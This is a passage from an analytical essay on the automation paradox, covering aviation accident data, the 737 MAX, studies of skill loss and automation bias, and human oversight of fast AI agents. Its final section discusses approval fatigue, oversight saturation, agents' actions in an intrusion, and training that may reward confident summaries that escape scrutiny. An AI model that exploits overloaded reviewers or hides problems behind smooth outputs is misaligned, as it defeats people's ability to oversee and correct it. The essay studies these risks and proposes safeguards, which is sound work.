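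Elvik and Voll met the same difficulty when they tested Amalberti's ideas on Norwegian railways. They fitted a curve in which accidents per train kilometre fall by a constant percentage each year, and found that risk dropped by more than 80 per cent between 1962 and 2011. But by then they expected only about 0.17 fatal train accidents a year. Over the next ten years, there would be 1.7 such accidents on average if that rate stayed flat and 1.4 if it kept falling by 4 per cent a year, a difference too small to detect by counting accidents.

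The evidence counts against a fixed lower limit on risk at any of the figures linked to Amalberti, though improvement may have slowed recently. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Barnett credits several causes, including collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and investigators.

### Loss-of-control accidents since 2014

Accidents in which the crew loses control of the aircraft are a better test of the paradox than accidents in general, because preventing most of them takes the skills that automation is supposed to erode. They caused 43 per cent of deaths in 2010–2014, but IATA recorded no such accidents in 2025. This had happened only once before, in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

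The 2025 count may not be final. IATA placed five of the year's accidents under "Other End State", a category for accidents that fit nowhere else or that investigators haven't yet explained. These five account for 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board. One was Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Some of the five could turn out to be losses of control. Investigators are often slow to settle such cases, and more than a third of the accidents from 2019 to 2023 still have no published final report.

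Even so, the number of loss-of-control accidents has probably fallen. There were 37 in 2010–2014, an average of 7.4 a year. If they still happened at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 1,600. But if all five unexplained accidents were losses of control, the total would not be unusual, because about one year in four would have five or fewer. IATA has also changed its definition of an accident since then, which makes the comparison less exact.

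For large jets alone, one year without a fatal loss-of-control accident is much weaker evidence. Boeing's figures, which Oliver and colleagues also cite, show 15 such accidents between 2006 and 2015. At that rate of 1.5 a year, we would expect about one year in five to have none.

A real fall in this type of accident would show that such accidents were not an unavoidable result of automation. Airlines and manufacturers worked on both the aircraft and pilots' preparation, so we could not tell from the fall alone which had caused it.

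### Rare large losses and the 737 MAX

A low average can conceal a few very bad events. In its summary of 2025, IATA says that risk is increasingly concentrated in rare but consequential accidents. Air India 171 and a mid-air collision over Washington caused more than three-quarters of the year's deaths on board, and the total death toll was the highest in seven years. The break-even calculation also assumed that disasters stay the same size and that safeguards never cause any. A fuller version is:

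expected harm = (disturbances × share mishandled × harm per disaster) + harm the safeguard causes

If flying has a tenth as many accidents but the average accident becomes ten times as bad, the safety gain disappears. This is unlikely in aviation, where the size of the aircraft limits most losses to a few hundred people. The possibility matters more for a nuclear plant or a dam, where one accident could outweigh decades of small safety gains.

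Boeing underestimated the last term in the formula with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when the angle of attack appeared too high. MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In October 2018 that sensor gave a false high reading on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

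The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its crash rate was more than two per million flights. The safeguards in the example prevented 0.9 disasters per million flights, so a safeguard that caused crashes at the MAX's rate would have caused more than twice as many disasters as it prevented. Yet IATA puts the worldwide fatality risk at 0.12 per million flights in 2018 and 0.09 in 2019, both below the five-year averages at the time. The MAX made such a small share of all flights that a very dangerous fault hardly affected the worldwide figure.

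Leveson's approach fits the case well, because MCAS did what its designers had specified, and the specification was unsafe. The designers had also counted on pilots to recognise the fault within seconds and switch off the motor that moves the tail, but most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash.

Crew readiness had saved the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed, when different pilots met the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to leave pilots enough control to override it, and the American regulator required pilots to complete new simulator training before flying the aircraft again.

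## Whether reliable automation weakens the people who back it up

The two Lion Air crews show that the people who back up a machine can make a great difference, but there are too few accidents to show whether years of reliable automation make those people worse. Researchers have therefore tested this directly by switching the automation off, or making it fail, and seeing how pilots, plant operators, drivers and doctors manage.

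### Lost skill, lost awareness and deference

Suppose a pharmacist checks prescriptions with a program that flags dangerous combinations of drugs, and one afternoon both she and the program miss one. She may have lost the skill to catch it, because after ten years of relying on the program she has forgotten that the two drugs react badly. Or she may know that they react badly but have lost awareness of the present situation, because she now only skims the records and didn't notice that this patient already takes the other drug. Or she may have noticed both drugs and felt a moment's doubt, but deferred to the machine (known as automation bias) and approved the prescription because the program had raised no flag.

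Gan and Gan draw the same distinction, and their model covers only the loss of skill. Other writers group loss of skill, reduced vigilance and overreliance on a machine's answers together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI system wears down the overseer, and they list studies of all three under the heading of degraded skills.

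Each effect requires a different test. To find out whether the pharmacist has lost skill, an examiner would switch the program off, give her the whole record and plenty of time, and compare her score with one from before she had the program. To test her awareness, he would interrupt an ordinary shift and ask what the last patient was taking. Deference is the hardest to isolate, because he would have to give the same dangerous prescriptions to pharmacists who have no program and to others whose program wrongly approves them, and check that both groups had looked at the names of the drugs.

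The effects also develop at different speeds. Skill fades over months or years, but a person can lose track of a situation in minutes and can defer to a machine on the first day she uses it. Only the loss of skill is erosion in Bainbridge's sense. On flight 447, Dubois was out of the cockpit when the trouble began, so he would not have fully known what was happening however well he could fly.

### Flying by hand and keeping track

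In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 89 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight director. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots still flew by hand fairly well. With neither aid, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on the way down to the airport, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying. That difference could easily be chance. They did worst when they had to break off the landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

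The pilots did much worse at navigation. A modern airliner has a flight management computer that follows the planned route by itself. The researchers asked the pilots to navigate without it, using radio beacons, a skill all 16 had learned but no longer practised.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
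| Find the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then didn't descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

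The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after disabling the alerts that would normally warn of them. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault. But 12 of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although the cockpit had other altimeters that worked.

In the last of the three, every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on flight 447. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column as a warning. Fourteen of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which is what Bonin needed to do. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they sorted the problem out, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had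 practised only a few familiar faults.

Casner and colleagues concluded that automation had left hand-flying skills mostly intact but had weakened the thinking that flying by hand requires. This fits older evidence. They describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review of skills in general, which found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them.

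But nobody had tested the 747 pilots before they spent years with automation. Navigating by beacon at an unfamiliar airport may be harder than holding a speed, and if so, some of the difference in performance would have existed when they qualified. The results are therefore better evidence that the pilots lacked some skills when tested than that they had lost them.

Casner and colleagues warn that their conclusion about hand-flying assumes the pilot mastered it in the first place, as all 16 of their pilots had. It might not hold for younger pilots if flying schools cut back on basic handling.

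### Recent practice and total experience

If skill fades with disuse, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than equally experienced pilots who have not. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested this on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline, straight after their annual licence check. Each pilot flew a simulator approach in a crosswind with one engine failed and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. The cloud was too low for a landing, so each had to climb away on the remaining engine.

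Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month controlled their speed better, but total flying hours made no detectable difference to how well they flew. After allowing for total hours, Ebbatson found a correlation of −0.44 between recent hand-flown approaches and how much a pilot's speed varied on the way down. Squaring that figure gives 0.19, so recent practice was associated with about a fifth of the variation in speed control. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in older, less automated aircraft used the controls more sparingly at some stages but did not hold speed, height or course any better.

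These pilots had all just passed a check, so the worst performers may have been missing. Ebbatson expected a wider spread among pilots in general. A more serious problem is that pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. A pilot who is good at it probably enjoys it more and does it more, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect.

Pilots have less control over how many landings a long-haul schedule includes. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers (co-pilots). The researchers chose nearly all of them at random and the airline sent them, so the sample was not made up of pilots confident enough to volunteer. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous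 month the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6.

The autopilot failed on the approach, and everyone had to land by hand. Seven of the 27 captains and two of the 30 first officers strayed outside the limits allowed in a licence test. If the two groups were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. In finer measurements, the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers, a difference much less likely to arise by chance.

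The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul routes. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance better than anything else the study measured. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

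This is good evidence that hand-flying gets worse without practice, but it does not show that automation is the main reason pilots lack practice. Long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are long, which was true before cockpit automation. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 1995 simulator study by Veillette that comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. In it, pilots used to highly automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots used to older cockpits.

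In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to NASA about unstable approaches flown by hand, and found no significant difference between traditional and advanced cockpits. This is evidence against the view that automation weakens pilots' manual skills, but voluntary reports are an imprecise measure because they depend on who chooses to write in.

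Pilots' own opinions are also weak evidence. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent thought automation had made their flying worse. But in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots rated their basic instrument flying highly and then flew five simple manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence.

The evidence that pilots lose skill is fairly strong for fine control of the aircraft. It is somewhat weaker for navigation and diagnosis, where the errors were more serious but researchers lack a baseline. None of these studies connects a pilot's score with the chance of an accident, and a rusty captain who strays from the ideal path in a simulator may still land safely every time.

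### Losing track while the machine works

Most experiments on the failure of automation use short laboratory sessions, in which participants don't have time to lose a skill that took years to build. Participants who cope badly when an automatic aid fails have probably lost track of what was happening or trusted the aid too much. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the fading of expertise that Bainbridge described, though people often cite them as if they did.

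A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it did worse. Psychologists call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, summarise its evidence in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

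The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system by how much work the machine did, then measured how closely people's results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. As the machine did more, people tended to do better at routine work (an average of 0.51), but they tended to do worse after a failure (−0.34) and to be less aware of the situation (−0.29). Because these figures are based on ranks, they don't show how large the changes were. The average for performance after a failure came from only nine of the experiments. Harm seemed most likely once the machine went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do.

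Few of those experiments used real operators doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Crews tested the plant's pressure-relief equipment with the help of a computer system, which had four versions ranging from fully manual to highly automated. During the work, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and by one measure they were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

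Wickens and colleagues replied that the effect concerns what happens when the automatic aid breaks down or gives bad advice. In the control room, the valve broke and the aid kept working, so it is hardly surprising that crews with more help coped at least as well. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

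Their other objections were about what the study could detect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine and unusual conditions. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight. The study also had only eight crews in each arm. A comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two results. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate loss.

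Answering a different critic, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Perrow that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not only in degree. They doubt that anyone can predict how people will perform in a complex system from experiments on simple tasks. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the 18 experiments, but their own evidence comes from one aid in one control room, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about complex work in general. The wider argument was still going on in 2024, when it was about what an experimenter should count as a failure of automation.

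The objection about what failed seems the most important, because it would allow both sides' results to be right. Automation that keeps working may help people through a breakdown in the plant, but leave them worse off when the automation itself fails. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) fits this explanation. In its complex control task, people with more automation reported less workload in both normal and disrupted phases, and they performed most consistently at the highest level of automation. On flight 447 the sensors and the automation that depended on them failed together, so the control-room result offers little reassurance about that kind of emergency.

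Mind-wandering may connect lost awareness with lost skill. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their 747 pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer running, 20 per cent of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Because there were only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

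Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and slowly lose them if they let their minds wander. But some people may be inattentive both when they supervise a computer and when they navigate for themselves, which would produce the same correlation between mind wandering and poor navigation without any loss of skill.

Research on cars is less consistent. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was helping to drive, while others did not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

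Laboratory studies give good evidence that people lose awareness when they back up automation, but it is unsettled whether this happens to experienced operators doing their ordinary work. The case is probably strongest for systems that choose actions and then fail without warning.

### Seeing the danger and leaving it to the machine

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column first published in the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which 76 drivers supervised a partly self-driving car on a test track. After the car had driven itself reliably for about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved aside, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one of the drivers let the car hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

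The drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They were not looking away, and they had not forgotten within half an hour how to brake. Instructions about the car's limits and reminders to keep supervising it did not prevent the crashes.

Automation bias occurs in many settings. The Straits Times column mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also follow an imperfect aid's bad advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Training and instructions had not prevented this.

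However, people do not always side with the automation. When Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a faulty altimeter, 12 followed that familiar dial and disregarded the computer's guidance on the flight director. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general habit of acting on whichever source has usually been right.

Of the three effects, deference has the most direct evidence that it can cause immediate harm. But it supports the paradox less than it first appears to, because people can defer to automation without losing any skill. The Volvo drivers were presumably as competent after half an hour as before, so sending them on a driving course would not address the problem.

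### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Gan and Gan discuss, compared examinations done without AI at several Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

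If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors working unaided missed about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before. The figures come from 795 examinations in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the detection rate is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be small.

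The study measures the right thing, the doctors' unaided performance, because the AI was off and they could not have been deferring to it. Its weakness is that nobody assigned the AI at random. Gan and Gan point out that a change in the doctors' effort or in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. The doctors may have had a heavier workload in the second period. If staff tended to use the AI for some kinds of patients, the patients examined without it would have differed from the earlier group.

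The speed of the change is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time in which to lose what they had built up over years. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and searched less actively when there was none. A doctor might reverse that habit within days of being told about it. The cause makes no difference to the patient being examined, but it matters a lot to a hospital deciding whether to retrain its doctors.

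A study of programmers provides better-controlled evidence on a different question, whether people learn a skill at all if a machine does the work while they are learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a library (ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI, on which the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster on average.

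Programmers who asked the assistant to explain the code or asked about the ideas behind it tended to learn well, while those who handed over the work learned least. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious to begin with and would have learned more anyway.

Because the assistant was allocated at random, the gap between the two groups is stronger evidence of causation than anything in the colonoscopy study. But the experiment covered only about an hour of learning, followed immediately by a test, and Gan and Gan note that it does not estimate how much an established skill deteriorates over the long term. A programmer who did badly on the quiz might catch up after a week of using the library, or might never need to catch up.

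Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with an AI system had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This evidence is harder to interpret, because we would expect less brain activity in a person who is doing less work, and the measurement does not show whether she could still write the essay alone.

There is reasonable evidence that AI can stop people from learning something, and one suggestive result that it can weaken experts' skills. The studies of pilots make the second claim more plausible, since there is no obvious reason why doctors' visual skills should last better than captains' manual flying skills.

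### What a long-term test would need

According to Gan and Gan, no existing evidence directly shows whether a change in practice alters a person's later ability to detect errors without help, or how long it takes to retrain someone who has lost that ability. To find out, they propose a long-term study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of their performance. To separate the three effects, researchers would also have to test awareness by interrupting people at work, and test deference by having the tool occasionally give a wrong answer without warning. In a hospital, the deference test would have to use recorded cases, because it would be unethical to plant errors in the care of real patients.

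In colonoscopy, researchers would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the true fall were half as big, they would need about 3,400. Both figures treat every examination as independent. Because each doctor does many examinations, researchers would actually need more, and extra patients would not make up for too few doctors.

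The study would also have to last for years. A three-month trial could not distinguish a fading skill from a habit of waiting for the machine. Researchers could separate the two by taking the tool away from some staff and testing them every week. If they recovered within days, the problem was probably habit or attention. A slow recovery that depended on practice would suggest lost skill.

Even a trial that followed experienced staff for several years would leave out the people Bainbridge worried about most, those who join after the automation and have never worked without it. Researchers would also need to follow new recruits and compare them with recruits who trained without automation. That comparison is getting harder to arrange, because each year fewer workplaces train anyone that way.

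Finally, the test has to include surprise. Ebbatson warns that pilots probably do better in a simulator than they would in the air, especially when something abnormal happens. His pilots also knew they would be flying on one engine without an autopilot, whereas the crew of flight 447 had no warning. To test readiness, researchers would have to hide the failure in an ordinary training session, and they could do so only once or twice with each pilot before the pilot began to expect it.

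## Whether the argument holds for AI systems too fast for people to monitor

The pilots, drivers and doctors in these studies had time to use whatever skill they had, but people who oversee AI agents may not. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval of each step. If an agent can do irreversible harm before anyone can notice and respond, relying on a person to step in will fail, however skilled that person is.

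The paradox is weaker in one way when an AI system is too fast for people to monitor. Safeguards can't do much harm by making people less ready to step in, because people wouldn't have had time to step in anyway. But a simpler danger remains, which is that an organisation relies on a human fallback that never worked.

### Review time and machine speed

The emergency on flight 447 lasted 263 seconds. An agent that takes one action a second would take 263 actions in that time. If its supervisor needed a minute to notice a problem and press a stop button, the agent would take 60 more actions before it stopped.

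A minute may be optimistic, because people usually have to work out what is happening before they can choose the right response. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports how long highly trained people took to do this in two well-known emergencies. The last column shows how many actions the same agent would take in that time.

| What people had to find out | Time taken | Actions at one a second |
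|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed | 8 minutes | 480 |
| Apollo 13: the source of the strange instrument readings | 17 minutes | 1,020 |
| Three Mile Island: the relief valve was stuck open | 2 hours 20 minutes | 8,400 |

With AI agents, it can take days to learn whose system is at fault. An intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its August technical report. The intrusion had ended a week earlier, so a faster response by OpenAI that day could not have stopped it.

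Even slow agents can overwhelm a reviewer if there are enough of them. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 tool calls an hour, or one every three minutes. Together they make 1,000 calls an hour, which gives a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. If she needs a minute to judge a call properly, she can check only 6 per cent of them.

If a reviewer can check only 60 of the 1,000 actions an AI system takes each hour, her skill matters much less than the number of actions. If harmful actions are scattered at random, a perfect reviewer catches 6 per cent of them, and one who has lost half her skill catches 3 per cent. Checking everything would take 17 reviewers working without breaks. Every action could instead wait for approval, but with one reviewer the queue would grow by 940 actions an hour.

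### Two failures in the stock market

Computers were trading shares too fast for people to follow long before today's AI agents existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the fall to a fund manager who used a computer program to sell about $4 billion of E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Scharre explains that the program finished the sale in about 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours, and that other firms' high-speed trading programs responded in ways that drove the price down further.

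The timing comes from press summaries of the regulators' report. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Drum (2010), in *What Caused Flash Crash*, quotes the report as saying that prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. This suggests that the responses of other traders and their programs contributed a lot to the fall, and that the pause interrupted those responses.

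A five-second pause barely gives a trader time to read a screen. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces a passage in which the regulators' staff say a pause gives traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. With a pause this short, resetting the algorithms probably mattered more. The case is therefore good evidence for automatic stops but provides little evidence about whether people can step in.

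The pause also covered only one market. A second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time, and PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* records that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors. Under a trial rule that followed, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market.

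The cause of the crash remains disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had far more time to react than traders in the E-mini market did, but still failed to use it. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software that its staff had copied to only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, incoming orders triggered an obsolete function that flooded the market with more orders. The SEC found that Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

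Knight's staff had 45 minutes, ten times as long as the crew of flight 447, and spent much of it trying to find the fault. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the obsolete function there too. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff did not generally read them. If the losses built up evenly, a rule that stopped trading at a loss of $20 million would have ended the episode in two minutes, before anyone understood it.

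### Weapons and the person who can stop them

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, drew on flight 447 and Perrow's theory to analyse autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets on their own. He used the flight to show that a complex system can confuse even trained people, and argued that pilots of a simpler aircraft would probably have understood what was happening. He concluded from Perrow's theory that militaries should expect some failures and ask how much damage a weapon could do before someone corrected it.

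Scharre calls the harm a weapon could do before people stop it the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon works, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to intervene. A person who must approve each attack can halt the weapon after its first mistake, but one who only supervises may act too late. Scharre compares such a supervisor to an inattentive passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

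Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March it misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the attack. The army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April an operator responded to a false missile track by making a battery ready, apparently without realising that it was set to fire automatically. The battery shot down a US Navy fighter. In both cases people failed to prevent the first error but quickly stopped the system from attacking other aircraft. He argues that a fully autonomous version could have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition.

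Flight 447 is a poor example to use when arguing that people should act as a fail-safe, because the pilots turned a minor fault into a crash. Scharre himself lists it among cases where people trusted automation too little and intervened unnecessarily. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), an article on the views of former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, uses the same accident to argue that handing control back to a person can create a new kind of error.

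The Patriot and autopilot cases differ mainly in what the person has to do. A Patriot operator can make the system safe by switching it off, whereas a pilot who takes over from an autopilot has to keep flying, as Scharre also points out in a footnote. A human fallback is much more plausible where stopping is safe, because pressing a button takes little skill, though someone still has to notice in time that the system needs to be stopped.

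*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory take too narrow a view of software-intensive military systems, and points to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. If that is right, some of the effort now put into supervising weapons would do more good years earlier, while programmers can still change the design.

### How agents wear out their overseers

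Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's AI agents overload the people who oversee them and gradually make those people worse at overseeing. A user has to do her own task while approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are correct and safe, and predicting their consequences. The information she needs is spread across plans, tool calls, messages and long passages of reasoning, which the agent produces faster than she can read. After enough requests for approval, she stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

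Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to question. The next version then gets even less scrutiny. They cite evidence for parts of this loop, such as users' preference for models that agree with them, but present the whole loop only as a possibility.

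Their remedies fall into six groups, and they recommend using several together:

- Adding deliberate friction, for instance by having the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- Choosing which actions need approval, and grouping related actions so that she can judge them together.
- Monitoring the quality of review, for instance by planting known errors or checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
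- Training people, including through regular work without AI.
- Scheduling breaks and rotating staff.
- Appointing reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving the work.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly agree with calls for better tools and explanations, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that the explanation may be wrong. They answer the claim that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary by noting that nobody has demonstrated such systems. These replies show that oversight needs more help than it gets, though not that the six remedies would be enough.

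Some of the remedies are hard to apply at this speed. Asking the reviewer to record her own judgement first makes each review slower, so she checks even fewer of the 1,000 events. Grouping 20 tool calls into one batch gives her 72 seconds per batch, which is still 3.6 seconds per call. Grouping helps only if she can judge the result without following every step, as she might with finished code that she can test.

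In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem oversight saturation, which occurs when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can meaningfully check. They warn that saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before it lets a serious failure through, because approvals still arrive on time while the scrutiny behind them disappears.

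The first proposed control limits how much each reviewer handles. Managers would track figures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each approval and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load passed the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This rule is strict if people must check everything, because at one event a minute, a single reviewer could oversee only three of the 50 agents.

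Reid and colleagues therefore also propose sorting actions by risk. Software would handle minor, reversible ones, and people would review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects. If 20 of the 1,000 events reached the reviewer each hour, she would have three minutes for each. But the software that chose those 20 would be the main safeguard for the other 980.

### Keep people in charge, automate the monitoring, or slow down

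Mitchell and colleagues think people can keep effective control if developers and employers design the work around them. This is plausible where the agent can wait for an answer and the reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that automation could even give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis, by processing information faster. But better working conditions cannot help a person who learns of an action only after it has done harm.

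Bainbridge had already concluded that only an automatic response could work for failures that fast. The five-second pause in 2010 was an automatic response that followed a simple rule. Automated checkers can now do much more demanding work. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers planted in software. They produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites this result as a reason not to demand human oversight everywhere. The systems still missed nine of the planted flaws, which may be acceptable for an extra check on software but not for the only safeguard on a weapon.

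The remaining option is to slow agents down or confine them enough that people can follow what they do. An organisation can make an agent wait before it deletes files or sends money, or give it a copy of a database to work on. These limits don't depend on people staying alert or on software detecting a mistake, but they remove some of the speed that people wanted from the agent.

Competition makes that loss harder to accept. A regulator can pause all trading in a market, but Scharre notes that in war no arbiter can call "time out". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that countries which fear losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation. A company whose rivals use faster agents faces similar pressure, though governments can set rules for companies much more easily than for armies.

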